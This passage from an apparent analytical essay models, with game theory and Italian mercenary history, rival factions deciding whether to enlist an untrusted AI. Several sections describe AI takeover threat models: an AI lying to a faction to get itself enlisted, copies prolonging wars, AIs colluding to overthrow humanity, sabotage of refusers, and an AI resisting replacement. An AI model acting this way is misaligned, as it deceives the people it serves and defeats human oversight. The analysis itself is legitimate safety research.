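The idea of subversion seems easier to apply to rival factions. A faction that is losing a war has less to protect by holding back, and an AI's help might be its only realistic chance of winning. Its stronger rival could be willing to refuse the AI but unable to trust the weaker side to do the same.

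### Why the models disagree

If one faction has already enlisted the AI, the deterrent effect of a larger shared loss on its rival depends on how much danger a second enlistment adds. If it adds none, the shared loss L cancels out, as before, and no loss is large enough to deter the rival.

Suppose instead that the second faction would enlist a different AI, with its own independent 10% chance of turning on everyone. The total danger is then 19%. The second faction gets 40.5 − 0.19L if it enlists its AI and 9 − 0.1L if it holds back, so above L = 350 it does better to hold back. Since L is also above 310, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Smaller increases in danger require a larger shared loss:

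| Total danger if both enlist an AI | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never |
| 12% | Above L = 1,750 |
| 15% | Above L = 670 |
| 19% | Above L = 350 |

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether a worse catastrophe can deter a race because Tan's basic model holds the danger fixed, while in Roussel and colleagues' model a country that pauses might win and prevent the catastrophe. When evenly matched countries compete at σ = 0.1, a country that pauses against a racing rival wins 18% of the time, which reduces the danger from 15% to about 12%. Because this reduction is modest, C has to be almost 9 to make up for the lower chance of winning.

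If σ is 0.05, the paused country wins less than 5% of the time, and the threshold rises to about 53. As that country's chance of winning approaches zero, the threshold keeps rising until no catastrophe is bad enough to make pausing worthwhile, as in Tan's model.

The RAND model matches Tan's once one country has accelerated, because the cost c is then the same whatever the other does. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. In a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author adds that mutual restraint can become the only stable outcome if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

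The danger added by a second enlistment would depend partly on whether both factions used the same AI. In Veld's story, Agent-4's hosts all ran copies with the same goals, so another host gave Agent-4 more opportunities to act on those goals but did not add an independent chance that they were bad. If an AI had a 20% chance of being treacherous, and a treacherous AI succeeded half the time with one host and three-quarters of the time with two, a second host would raise the chance of a successful betrayal from 10% to 15%.

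Two AIs from different makers could be more dangerous than one, since either might turn on everyone. But they might also interfere with each other, or share the same flaws if their makers trained them similarly, and the total could then be below 19%. The models can't show which of these would happen, because that depends on the particular AIs.

Whether restraint is rational also depends on timing. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model countries before a race begins, while he models them during one. A faction could move from the first situation to the second overnight if it learned that its rival had already accepted the AI's help. At L = 400, accepting would then become the better choice, unless a second acceptance added much to the danger.

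## How fear of the rival can bring about the enlistment both want to avoid

In an assurance game, such as the worked example at L = 400, both factions may enlist the AI even if neither wants an advantage, because a faction that expects its rival to enlist the AI will do so too.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates the problem with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone. But a hunter might leave if he suspects another doesn't understand the plan, can't resist a rabbit or doubts somebody else. If he voices his suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to leave, and so more reason to leave themselves.

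People can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

### How much trust restraint requires

A faction that doesn't know what its rival will do can make two mistakes. If it enlists the AI when its rival would have held back, it gets 81 − 0.1L instead of 50, which costs it 0.1L − 31 points. If it holds back when its rival enlists the AI, it loses 36 points, however large L is. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice if:

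p(0.1L − 31) ≥ 36(1 − p)

The lowest value of p that satisfies this is the *trust threshold*:

p = 36 / (5 + 0.1L)

| Shared loss (L) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 310 | 100% |
| 400 | 80% |
| 500 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 3,500 | 10% |

Below L = 310, the factions are in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough to stop them from enlisting the AI. Above 310, a greater danger lowers the threshold of trust they need, but never to zero unless a second enlistment adds to the danger. If a second enlistment raised the chance of betrayal from 10% to 15%, the threshold at L = 400 would be 60% instead of 80%.

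Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives states into such conflicts more than anything else does. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts the others, while a well-fed one can wait to see what they do. A faction that could survive an attack by an AI-assisted enemy can also wait. Suppose better defences gave a faction without the AI a 30% chance of beating a rival that had it, rather than 10%. The trust threshold would then be 18 / (5 + 0.1L). At L = 400 that is 40%, half of what it was before, even though the AI is no less dangerous.

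### From a precaution to a preemptive move

Suppose a government and a rebel army are fighting a civil war, L is 400, and each side thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will refuse the AI's help. Both estimates are above the 80% threshold, so both sides hold back.

The government then tests the AI on an isolated computer to find out what the rebels could do with it. An informer tells the rebels about the test but doesn't know its purpose. The rebels believe that a government planning to enlist the AI would certainly run such a test, and that a government planning not to would run one 30% of the time. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and lower their estimate of the chance that the government will hold back from 90% to 73%. That is below the threshold, so they enlist the AI before the government can. When the government finds out,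 it does the same. Each side ends up with 5 points instead of 50, and each has new evidence that it was right to be suspicious.

The rebels reasoned correctly from what they knew. If L had been 500, the same reasoning would have led them to hold back, since 73% is above the 65% threshold. But if they had assumed the worst and taken the test as proof, they would have enlisted the AI no matter how large L was.

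Jervis uses the term *security dilemma* for the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He thinks the dilemma is much worse when leaders don't understand it. A government that believes its peaceful intentions are obvious will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its precautions. In 1949, for example, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming to be the target of the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." The government in the civil war might interpret a rebel protest about its test the same way.

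In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis called this pattern the *spiral model*. Each side's precautions look like threats to the other, which responds with precautions of its own. A false belief can sustain a spiral, such as the Soviet belief that the United States was also cheating on the ban on biological weapons. An accident can too, such as the mistaken bombing of a city.

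*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, gives several explanations for spirals. Governments tend to underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, to think the other side forced them into it, and to assume the other side knows this. Schoolbooks that leave out a country's past wrongs make its citizens less likely to see why foreigners fear it. Governments may also expect threats to make others give in, when threats more often provoke resistance.

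### Whether fear feeds on itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examined how far such suspicion can grow. In the chapter "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", he imagines going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar might shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to, and so on. It seems that a small temptation to shoot first could grow with each round of this reasoning until both men fire.

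Schelling found that if both sides are rational and well informed, the danger either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty. He gives each side some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality, and assumes that both sides know these probabilities. At L = 400, a faction can tolerate up to a 20% chance that its rival will enlist the AI. If each side has a 15% chance of doing so by mistake, and both know it, both hold back, and worrying about the other's worries doesn't add to the danger. If one side's chance is 25%, the other enlists the AI in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, enlists it too.

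Fear can build up gradually if people act out of nervousness instead of calculation. For example, a householder's trembling hand frightens a burglar, whose fright then alarms the householder. Schelling thinks a group of rational people can behave similarly when it decides by vote. Its members have different thresholds for attacking, so more of them vote to attack as the enemy seems more dangerous.

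An unreliable warning system can have the same effect on a single rational decision-maker. A government that fears surprise can act on weaker evidence of an attack. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm, which gives its enemy a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

Suppose each faction has an 8% chance of enlisting the AI on a false alarm, plus half of what it believes its rival's chance to be. Each side's chance rises from 8% to 12%, then 14%, then 15%, and settles at 16%, which is still low enough for restraint at L = 400. If each instead adds three-quarters of its rival's chance, the figure rises toward 32%. Once it passes the 20% limit, both do better to enlist the AI deliberately. The two cases start with the same suspicion and differ only in how strongly the factions react to each other.

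### How players behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people react to a rival's risk-taking. They recruited participants online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

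A player who won or tied after choosing unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionately lower for players who had sometimes chosen safe development.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general willingness to gamble, measured separately, would affect the player's choices. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of choices were unsafe at each level of risk. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, 64% of choices were unsafe.

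The clearest other pattern was that players tended to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, with a coefficient of 0.64 (p = 0.001). For a player who had just played safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high after an unsafe choice by the opponent as after a safe one. Players who were falling behind also played unsafe more often, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

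These findings are exploratory. Even the link with the opponent's last choice narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance (0.28, p = 0.057). They also caution that each choice depended on everything that had happened in the race, so the figures don't show that one player's choice caused the other's. Players who copied an unsafe opponent may have feared losing, but they may also have been retaliating or imitating.

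The game differed from the factions' problem in two important ways. A reckless winner could lose his own earnings but not his rival's. And two players who both chose unsafe development in a round got 2 points each, compared with 1 each if both chose safe development, so a single round was not a prisoner's dilemma.

Over the whole race, however, the two higher-risk versions resemble an assurance game for players who must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe. In an average race with a maximum risk of 60%, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players about 27. The payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han give imply a trust threshold of about 68% when the maximum risk is 60%, and only 3% when it is 90%. Playing safe therefore required much less trust at the higher risk, yet players were no more cautious. This comparison leaves out mixed strategies,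 such as playing unsafe once to gain half a step and then playing safe, but it gives some reason to doubt that the trust people require falls as neatly as the formula implies when the danger grows.

### When firmness works better than reassurance

If fear is the problem, a faction should avoid alarming its rival. But Jervis warns against treating every rival as frightened. He thinks British leaders in the 1930s saw Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate partly because of their views about what caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany content with its borders, but it helped to destroy Europe.

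The MIT handout describes a *deterrence model* in which concessions lead to conflict. A government makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, but its rival takes this as weakness, demands more, and ignores a later warning even though the government means it. Threats work better than concessions in this model but make matters worse in the spiral model. According to the handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor, and conciliation is safer when the rival sincerely believes its demands are legitimate.

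Suppose that in the worked example the government's L is 400 but the rebels' is only 100. The rebels would then enlist the AI even if they were sure the government wouldn't. If the government reassured them and held back, they could enlist it alone and get 71 points, leaving the government with −31. A credible threat to enlist the AI in response might stop them, because they would get 35 points if both sides enlisted it and 50 if neither did. If the rebels' L were also 400, they wouldn't need to be deterred, and the government's preparations to carry out the threat could look to them like the start of an enlistment.

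### Signals that only a restrained faction would send

The government can't settle the rebels' doubts just by promising restraint, since it would make the same promise if it were planning to enlist the AI. A costly signal may be more convincing. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy sides to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the theory further in a 2005 book on the Cold War, which describes how states that mistrust each other enough may attack now for fear of being attacked later.

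Suppose the rebels will enlist the AI unless the government convinces them that it will hold back. A government with L = 400 intends to hold back. It gets 50 points if the rebels believe it will and 5 if they don't, so it gains 45 points by reassuring them. A government with L = 100 plans to betray them. It gets 71 points if they believe it will hold back and 35 if they don't, so it gains 36 points by deceiving them. If sending a reassuring signal lowered the sender's score by 40 points, only the government that intends to hold back would send it.

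Some signals of restraint require a deceiver to give up far more than an honest sender. The government could physically disconnect its weapons from every network an AI might use to direct them, and let rebel officers watch. If reconnecting them took six months, a government about to enlist the AI would lose most of the benefit, while one that intended restraint would give up little it planned to use. The honest government would still run a risk, because it would need six months to respond in kind if the rebels enlisted the AI anyway.

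Jervis suggests reducing this kind of risk by splitting a large exchange into several small ones, so neither side loses much if the other cheats. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because neither can do business without both.

Espionage can also reassure a rival. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online post about the book, quotes Schelling on the physicist Leo Szilard's idea that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity from prosecution. Those spies may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing a surprise attack. In the civil war, an informer who knew why the government had run its test could have prevented the rebels' mistake.

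Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong evidence that signals change behaviour in the direction it predicts. But Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found a bias against reassurance in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took another country's aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but were sceptical of its costly signals of good intentions. If leaders share this bias, the rebels might still see the test as a sign of hostility after watching the government disconnect its weapons.

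## What a hired power gains from serving both sides

An AI with its own aims is a third party to the conflict. It can choose whom to help and on what terms, and it can deal with both factions at once. The worked example treats an untrusted AI like a gun that might explode, and its payoffs leave out what the AI wants.

Suppose copies of the same AI serve the government and the rebels in the civil war described earlier. Each copy knows its host's plans, so if the copies can communicate, they know more about the war than either commander does. They might prolong the war, since each side needs them only while the fighting lasts. They might also decide who wins. The payoff of 45 − 0.1L for mutual enlistment leaves out this possibility, because it is based on even odds between two factions with the same help.

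The AI could also talk the second faction into enlisting it. News of an ambiguous test was enough to push the rebels' trust in the government below their 80% threshold, and the AI could do the same by claiming that the government had already accepted its help. The rebels would learn nothing from this claim if they thought the AI would make it whether or not it was true. But if they thought the AI would make it only 40% of the time when it was false, their trust would drop from 90% to 78%. Since that is below the threshold, a single lie might be enough for an AI that had earned some trust on small tasks.

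### Humans and AIs on every side

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, expects future conflicts to have humans and AIs on every side, rather than AI against humanity. He expects AIs to differ in their values, as people do, and to quarrel among themselves. He thinks wars start when the institutions that keep the peace break down, and that agents with different values can live together under law.

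If an AI escaped from an American company and joined North Korea, Barnett would say it was aligned with someone its maker disliked. North Korea has the same complaint about AIs that serve the United States. According to a comment under *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, an online forum post, economic models of war typically assume that people's aims are entirely separate, yet they do not generally predict war between well-informed people who can negotiate, because war usually leaves them worse off than trade.

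Barnett's description fits factions that each enlist their own AI, but fits less well if both enlist the same one. In the North Korean example, a maker that could reliably give its AI the intended goals would have prevented the escape. Human hostility gives the AI somewhere to go, but it leaves because of its own aims. Giving AIs the intended goals might well be easier than settling every human quarrel.

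### Bargaining with an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model to conflict between humans and AIs. If two sides have an even chance of winning a war over some resources, and the war would destroy 20% of them, each side can expect 40% of the original total by fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

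Two sides may still fight if they disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects war to yield 56% of what is at stake, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought before. They may also fight if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. An AI that is growing stronger could demand better terms later, so humans have a reason to attack early, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. Some bargains themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker afterward and less able to insist on whatever it had received in return.

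Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war. He is more hopeful about trade, which he and the legal scholar Peter Salib examine in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They start from the fact that a company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that expects to be replaced has a reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs.

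A simple agreement between humans and AIs not to attack each other would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. An AI could then earn computing power for its own projects by, for example, finding a cure for a deadly cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future exchanges. Legal penalties would also start to deter AIs, because they would have something to lose. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Assadi defends similar rights but would limit them to AIs whose desires persist from one context to another. He thinks such rights make little sense for current models such as Claude 4.5 Opus.

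In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib accepts that trade fails as a solution if both sides can foresee a date when war will come or when they will have nothing left to exchange. Each would expect the other to attack just before that date, then just before that, and so on back to the present.

Salib thinks trade could continue even after AIs surpass humans at everything. He gives the example of a tax lawyer who charges clients $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She saves money by paying a slower preparer $300 for an hour's work, because her own half-hour is worth $1,000. An AI might hire humans for the same reason. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that the AI might pay them less than they need to live on, or that explaining the work might take more effort than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen.

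The argument for trade mostly treats humans as a single party. If they are split into hostile factions, an AI that can contract with anyone can sell its help to both. It would have a reason not to destroy its customers, but also a reason to keep them from making peace. Salib and Goldstein say that giving AIs rights would make it possible to impose legal duties on them too. One such duty could be to refuse work from both sides of a war, but warring factions rarely accept the authority of the same court.

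### Whether AIs would collude with each other

An AI on one side could also make a deal with a different AI on the other. The most direct debate about this took place in July 2025, after Kokotajlo (2025) reposted a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin argued that people with capable AIs of their own would be much harder to wipe out than *AI 2027* assumes. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that having several AIs doesn't make people safer if all of them are misaligned. He thought superintelligent AIs in that position would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

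The commenter GideonF doubted this. With three such AIs, one might help humans defeat the other two in exchange for, for example, 80% of all future resources, rather than take a third. If the plot were certain to succeed and humans were certain to win with the informer's help, the AI would gain more by informing if it saw more than a 42% chance that humans would keep their promise. If the plot had only an even chance of success, 21% would be enough. This assumes the AI gets nothing if humans break their promise and values twice the resources twice as much.

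Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought no deal of this kind could be genuine, because humans couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to check its compliance, it would build those tools to deceive them.

Tom Davidson, another participant, asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some human group, since a single AI that sided with humans could expose all the others. Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals but did not think this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought the AIs would probably find a way to communicate, and humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources. Once AIs passed some level of ability, humans would also be unable to tell which AI's accusations were true.

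Davidson replied that being able to communicate would make AIs no better at dealing with each other than with humans. Humans could also rely on legal institutions they were committed to upholding, whereas AIs plotting a coup would be making promises to each other while lying to everyone else. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win. An AI that valued each additional resource less than the last might accept a small share, which a few people could offer without all of humanity agreeing.

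Finnveden expected the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they wouldn't have to rely on promises. He thought a few individuals would struggle, without a government's support, to give an AI lasting legal rights, or weapons it could use to punish a broken promise. A large bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI with modest wants. He put the chance that humans would make generous offers below 50%, even if such offers would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at pursuing useful deals and that humans might not.

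None of them had evidence from AIs of this kind, and the answer may depend on how the AIs were made. Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion that even if hundreds of companies were training AIs, they would use similar methods and data. Such AIs might have similar goals and find it easier to cooperate. But AIs with different goals might also cooperate. European empires often fought each other and then made peace at the expense of their native allies, as Britain did in 1783 when it ceded the lands of its Native American allies to the United States.

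Davidson's suggestion is less reassuring when the human group is one side of a war. A faction fighting for survival might offer an AI far more than humanity as a whole would, including part of whatever it took from its rival. The offer might well split the AIs, but it would do so by enlisting one of them and giving it influence over the outcome, which both factions wanted to avoid. The rival could then make a higher offer.

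### Armies under contract

Italian cities faced a similar problem with human mercenaries. Between about 1350 and 1454, Milan, Venice, Florence, Naples, the papacy and many smaller states fought each other largely with hired armies. Their captains were called *condottieri*, after the *condotta*, the contract they served under.

A condotta set out how many soldiers the captain would bring and what the employer would pay for them each month. The captain usually received an advance to equip his men, which the employer deducted from their pay. In the fourteenth century the contract often lasted only a few months. Later contracts usually had a fixed term followed by an optional one, so an employer could keep the captain for another six months or a year if the war continued. Officials inspected the soldiers and their horses to make sure the captain wasn't charging for men he didn't have. Many contracts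 also barred him from fighting his former employer for a set period after he left.

That ban dealt with the most obvious danger, that a captain who knew a city's defences would sell his services to its enemy. But it was hard to enforce against someone with an army, and the enemy might offer him enough to break it.

John Hawkwood, an English soldier who arrived in Italy in 1361, showed how much a captain could earn by being willing to serve any side. He fought for Pisa against Florence, and stayed with Pisa in 1364 when Florence bribed most of his company to leave. He later served Milan, then in 1372 switched to the pope, one of its enemies. In 1375, when a truce left his men without a war, he led them towards Tuscany. Florence paid him 130,000 florins not to attack it for five years, and Pisa, Siena, Lucca and Arezzo paid him too. Florence and the pope went to war soon afterwards, so for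 a time Hawkwood was serving the pope while holding a fortune from Florence.

He changed sides again in 1377, joining Florence and Milan against the pope, and married an illegitimate daughter of Milan's ruler. From 1380 he worked mostly for Florence, which eventually gave him citizenship, a pension and dowries for his daughters. He died there in 1394, and the city buried him with great ceremony.

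### Why no city could disarm alone

A city that stopped hiring captains would have saved a lot of money, but its rivals could then have hired them. Even if no city had hired them, the captains would still have had their soldiers. Companies without employers lived by plunder and extortion, and the historian William Caferro counts more than 30 raids on Siena's territory between 1342 and 1399. A city might therefore hire a captain partly to stop him from attacking it.

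In Veld's story, Agent-4 sabotages the military software of those who refuse it. This made restraint harder than in the worked example, where an AI that nobody enlists does no harm. In practice, an untrusted AI might also punish those who refuse it.

Popes and cities formed several leagues against the mercenary companies in the fourteenth century. These generally failed because members left, paid for their own protection or kept hiring mercenaries. A city that bought off a company also tended to send it towards its neighbours with more money. The cities would have done better by refusing together, but each had good reason to make a separate deal.

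### Carmagnola and Sforza

Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola, had won back much of the duchy of Milan for its duke, Filippo Maria Visconti. The two fell out, and in 1425 Carmagnola offered his services to Venice, which was about to go to war with Milan. He defeated the Milanese at Maclodio in 1427 but then released many of his prisoners, who could fight again. His later campaigns were slow. The Venetians knew he was still in contact with Visconti and had to consider whether he was negotiating for them or for himself.

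Venice kept raising the rewards of its hired general, Carmagnola, until 1431, when he failed to support a Venetian fleet that the Milanese then destroyed near Cremona. The next spring the Council of Ten, which handled state security, invited him to Venice for consultations and arrested him. It tortured him, convicted him of treason and beheaded him in May 1432. Historians still disagree about whether he was a traitor or only a cautious general who wanted to keep his options open. Venice couldn't be sure either, and it feared that he would take his knowledge and soldiers back to Milan if dismissed.

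Francesco Sforza kept his options open more successfully. He had fought for Milan against Carmagnola at Maclodio. In 1433 he seized papal lands on the Adriatic coast, and the pope responded by recognising him as their governor and hiring him. He then fought for Florence and Venice against Visconti. Visconti had no sons, and in 1441 he tried to win Sforza back by giving him his only daughter in marriage, with the city of Cremona as her dowry. They fought again within a few years and were reconciled shortly before Visconti died in August 1447.

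The Milanese declared a republic and hired Sforza to defend it against Venice. He destroyed the Venetian army at Caravaggio in September 1448. The next month he promised Venice territory in return for help taking Milan, and he turned his army on his employers. In 1449 Venice became alarmed at his progress and made peace with the republic, but he continued the siege. By February 1450 the Milanese were starving. A crowd overthrew the government, and the city accepted Sforza as its duke.

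Each employer had a good reason to hire Sforza. He was one of the best generals in Italy, and if one state turned him away, he could work for its enemy. But every contract helped him keep his army together and gain lands of his own, until he no longer needed an employer. His career also illustrates Salib's warning about a foreseeable end to trade. Because the ageing duke had no son, everyone could foresee that Sforza would have a chance to take the duchy, which was worth far more to him than further contracts.

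### What changed at Lodi

In April 1454 Sforza and Venice made peace at Lodi, and Venice recognised him as duke of Milan. War had exhausted them both, and the Ottoman conquest of Constantinople in 1453 had given Venice a more urgent enemy. Later that year, Milan, Venice and Florence formed a league to defend one another for 25 years, and Naples and the pope soon joined.

The league's main effect on the captains was to reduce demand for their services. A captain who left one member had fewer enemies to sell himself to, and if he attacked another member, the rest were supposed to resist him together. The league didn't abolish hired armies, and its members agreed to keep troops even in peacetime.

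Jacopo Piccinino, who led a company that had long been Sforza's rival, tested the arrangement almost at once. Venice had dismissed him after the peace, and in 1455 he invaded Sienese territory. Sforza, the pope and others sent troops against him and drove him to the coast. The league was not fully united, since the king of Naples gave him some protection. Still, Piccinino didn't win a state of his own. A later king of Naples arrested him in 1465, and he died in custody.

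League members still fought each other several times between the Peace of Lodi in 1454 and the French invasion of 1494. But these wars were more limited than the earlier ones, and no captain repeated what Sforza had done at Milan. The cities had not managed to refuse mercenaries while they were at war with one another. They reduced the danger by making peace, which Sforza helped negotiate once he had what he wanted.

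### Machiavelli and his critics

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official and political writer, condemned mercenaries in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He thought they were disloyal and undisciplined, and that no employer could win by hiring them, because a bad captain would lose the war and a good one would seek power for himself. Sforza was one of his main examples. He wrote that Venice could neither keep using Carmagnola nor safely dismiss him, and so had to kill him.

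Hawkwood served Florence well, but Machiavelli says he never won a victory that would have tested his loyalty. If he had, Florence would have been at his mercy. A captain's good conduct while he depends on his employer is weak evidence of how he will act when he doesn't, and the same is true of an AI's good behavior in a limited role.

Later historians found mercenaries more loyal than Machiavelli claimed. *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (Mallett, 1974) describes how fifteenth-century states, especially Venice, gave captains longer contracts and kept many of them on in peacetime. These states also granted captains estates and sent civilian officials to watch over their armies. Many captains spent much of their careers with one employer. Bartolomeo Colleoni, for instance, changed sides several times when he was younger but commanded Venice's army from 1455 until his death in 1475. *Continuity,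 Long-Term Service, and Permanent Forces* (Caferro, 2008) finds that even in the fourteenth century, Florence rehired many of the same mercenaries for years.

Machiavelli also had a motive to exaggerate, since he wanted Florence to replace mercenaries with a citizen militia. He claimed that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari in 1440, after falling from his horse, but modern historians put the deaths in the hundreds.

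Mallett and Caferro are more persuasive than Machiavelli about the usual relationship between captains and cities. They show that pay, supervision and the prospect of more work could keep most captains in line. But Machiavelli's point about the exceptional captain still holds, because losing control once could be enough to bring down a state. Milan's arrangements with its mercenaries had worked well enough for decades before Sforza took the city.

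### Where the comparison breaks down

The controls that Mallett describes worked partly because captains were rivals. Sforza's company and the Piccinino family's had fought for a generation, and a city threatened by one could often hire the other. Captains did sometimes spare each other's men or prolong a profitable war, but they had no common purpose beyond that. Copies of the same AI might share every goal and have no reason to compete. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, to make it harder for them to act together, and giving each a strong attachment to a particular country. The second measure might prevent collusion but would also make each AI more willing to be used as a weapon in human conflicts.

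Captains were also mortal, and a dead captain couldn't serve a rival. Venice could execute Carmagnola, and once Hawkwood died, Florence didn't have to worry about him working for Milan. A government that deleted an AI from its own computers wouldn't have that assurance if its rival was running the same AI.

A mercenary captain was rarely stronger than the states that hired him. He needed regular pay, food for thousands of men and horses, and somewhere to spend the winter. Sforza took Milan only when it was bankrupt, divided and starving, and he then stayed to govern it. Cities could satisfy most captains with money, land or a title. An AI that wanted unlimited resources would be harder to satisfy, and if it became stronger than both factions, it would not need to bargain with either.

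## Whether a promise can bind when the contest is decided once

If two factions promise each other to refuse the AI, no court will punish the one that breaks its word. When L is below 310 in the worked example, each side does better by enlisting the AI even if it is certain the other will keep its promise. People keep many promises that no court enforces because they expect to deal with each other again, and a cheat could be punished then. But an AI strong enough to decide the conflict might leave no later chance to punish the cheat.

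### How repetition sustains cooperation

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes two computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. For the first, he invited game theorists to submit programs, and each of the 14 entries played every other for 200 rounds. The simplest entry won. It was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results and invited new entries. He received 62, and tit for tat won again.

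Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it cooperated for long runs with most programs it met, while programs that tried to exploit others did badly against each other. Axelrod found a similar pattern on the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often stopped shooting to kill. Each side had reason to hold its fire because the other could retaliate later. The arrangement broke down when commanders ordered regular raids.

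Axelrod called the weight of expected later dealings the *shadow of the future*. To measure it, suppose that the factions play the worked example repeatedly, and that if either enlists the AI, the other responds by enlisting it in every later round. A faction that cheats gains the difference between temptation (enlisting alone) and reward (mutual restraint), once. It then loses the difference between reward and punishment (mutual enlistment) in each round that follows. Restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least:

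(temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment) = (31 − 0.1L) / 36

This comes to 86% at L = 0 and 31% at L = 200. With these payoffs, the same figures apply if both sides play tit for tat.

Each side also has to see what the other did. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes a harmless act for cheating, it retaliates, the other retaliates back, and they can keep retaliating in turn indefinitely. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) therefore treats the ability to recognise cheating and respond in kind as a condition for reciprocity to work. The rebels who misread the government's test in the civil war example would have had this problem no matter how many rounds lay ahead.

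### When one round settles the rest

The formula assumes that the factions meet again whatever happens, but a real AI takeover would end the repetition. A faction that foresees this may show more restraint, because it will count all the lost rounds as part of L. A decisive victory for one side is more damaging to the promise, because the loser can no longer retaliate if the winner cheated.

Suppose there is some chance that a faction that enlists the AI alone settles the contest for good, and keeps its advantage in every later round. The threat of retaliation then counts only in the remaining cases. The figure that has to reach (31 − 0.1L) / 36 is now the chance of another round in which the victim can still hit back. Even if the factions were certain to meet again, restraint would fail once enlisting the AI alone was too likely to be decisive:

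| Shared loss (L) | Lowest chance of another round | Highest tolerable chance that enlisting alone is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 | 58% | 42% |
| 200 | 31% | 69% |
| 300 | 3% | 97% |

If enlisting alone always decides the contest, a faction compares 50 with 81 − 0.1L in every round, as it would if the game were played once.

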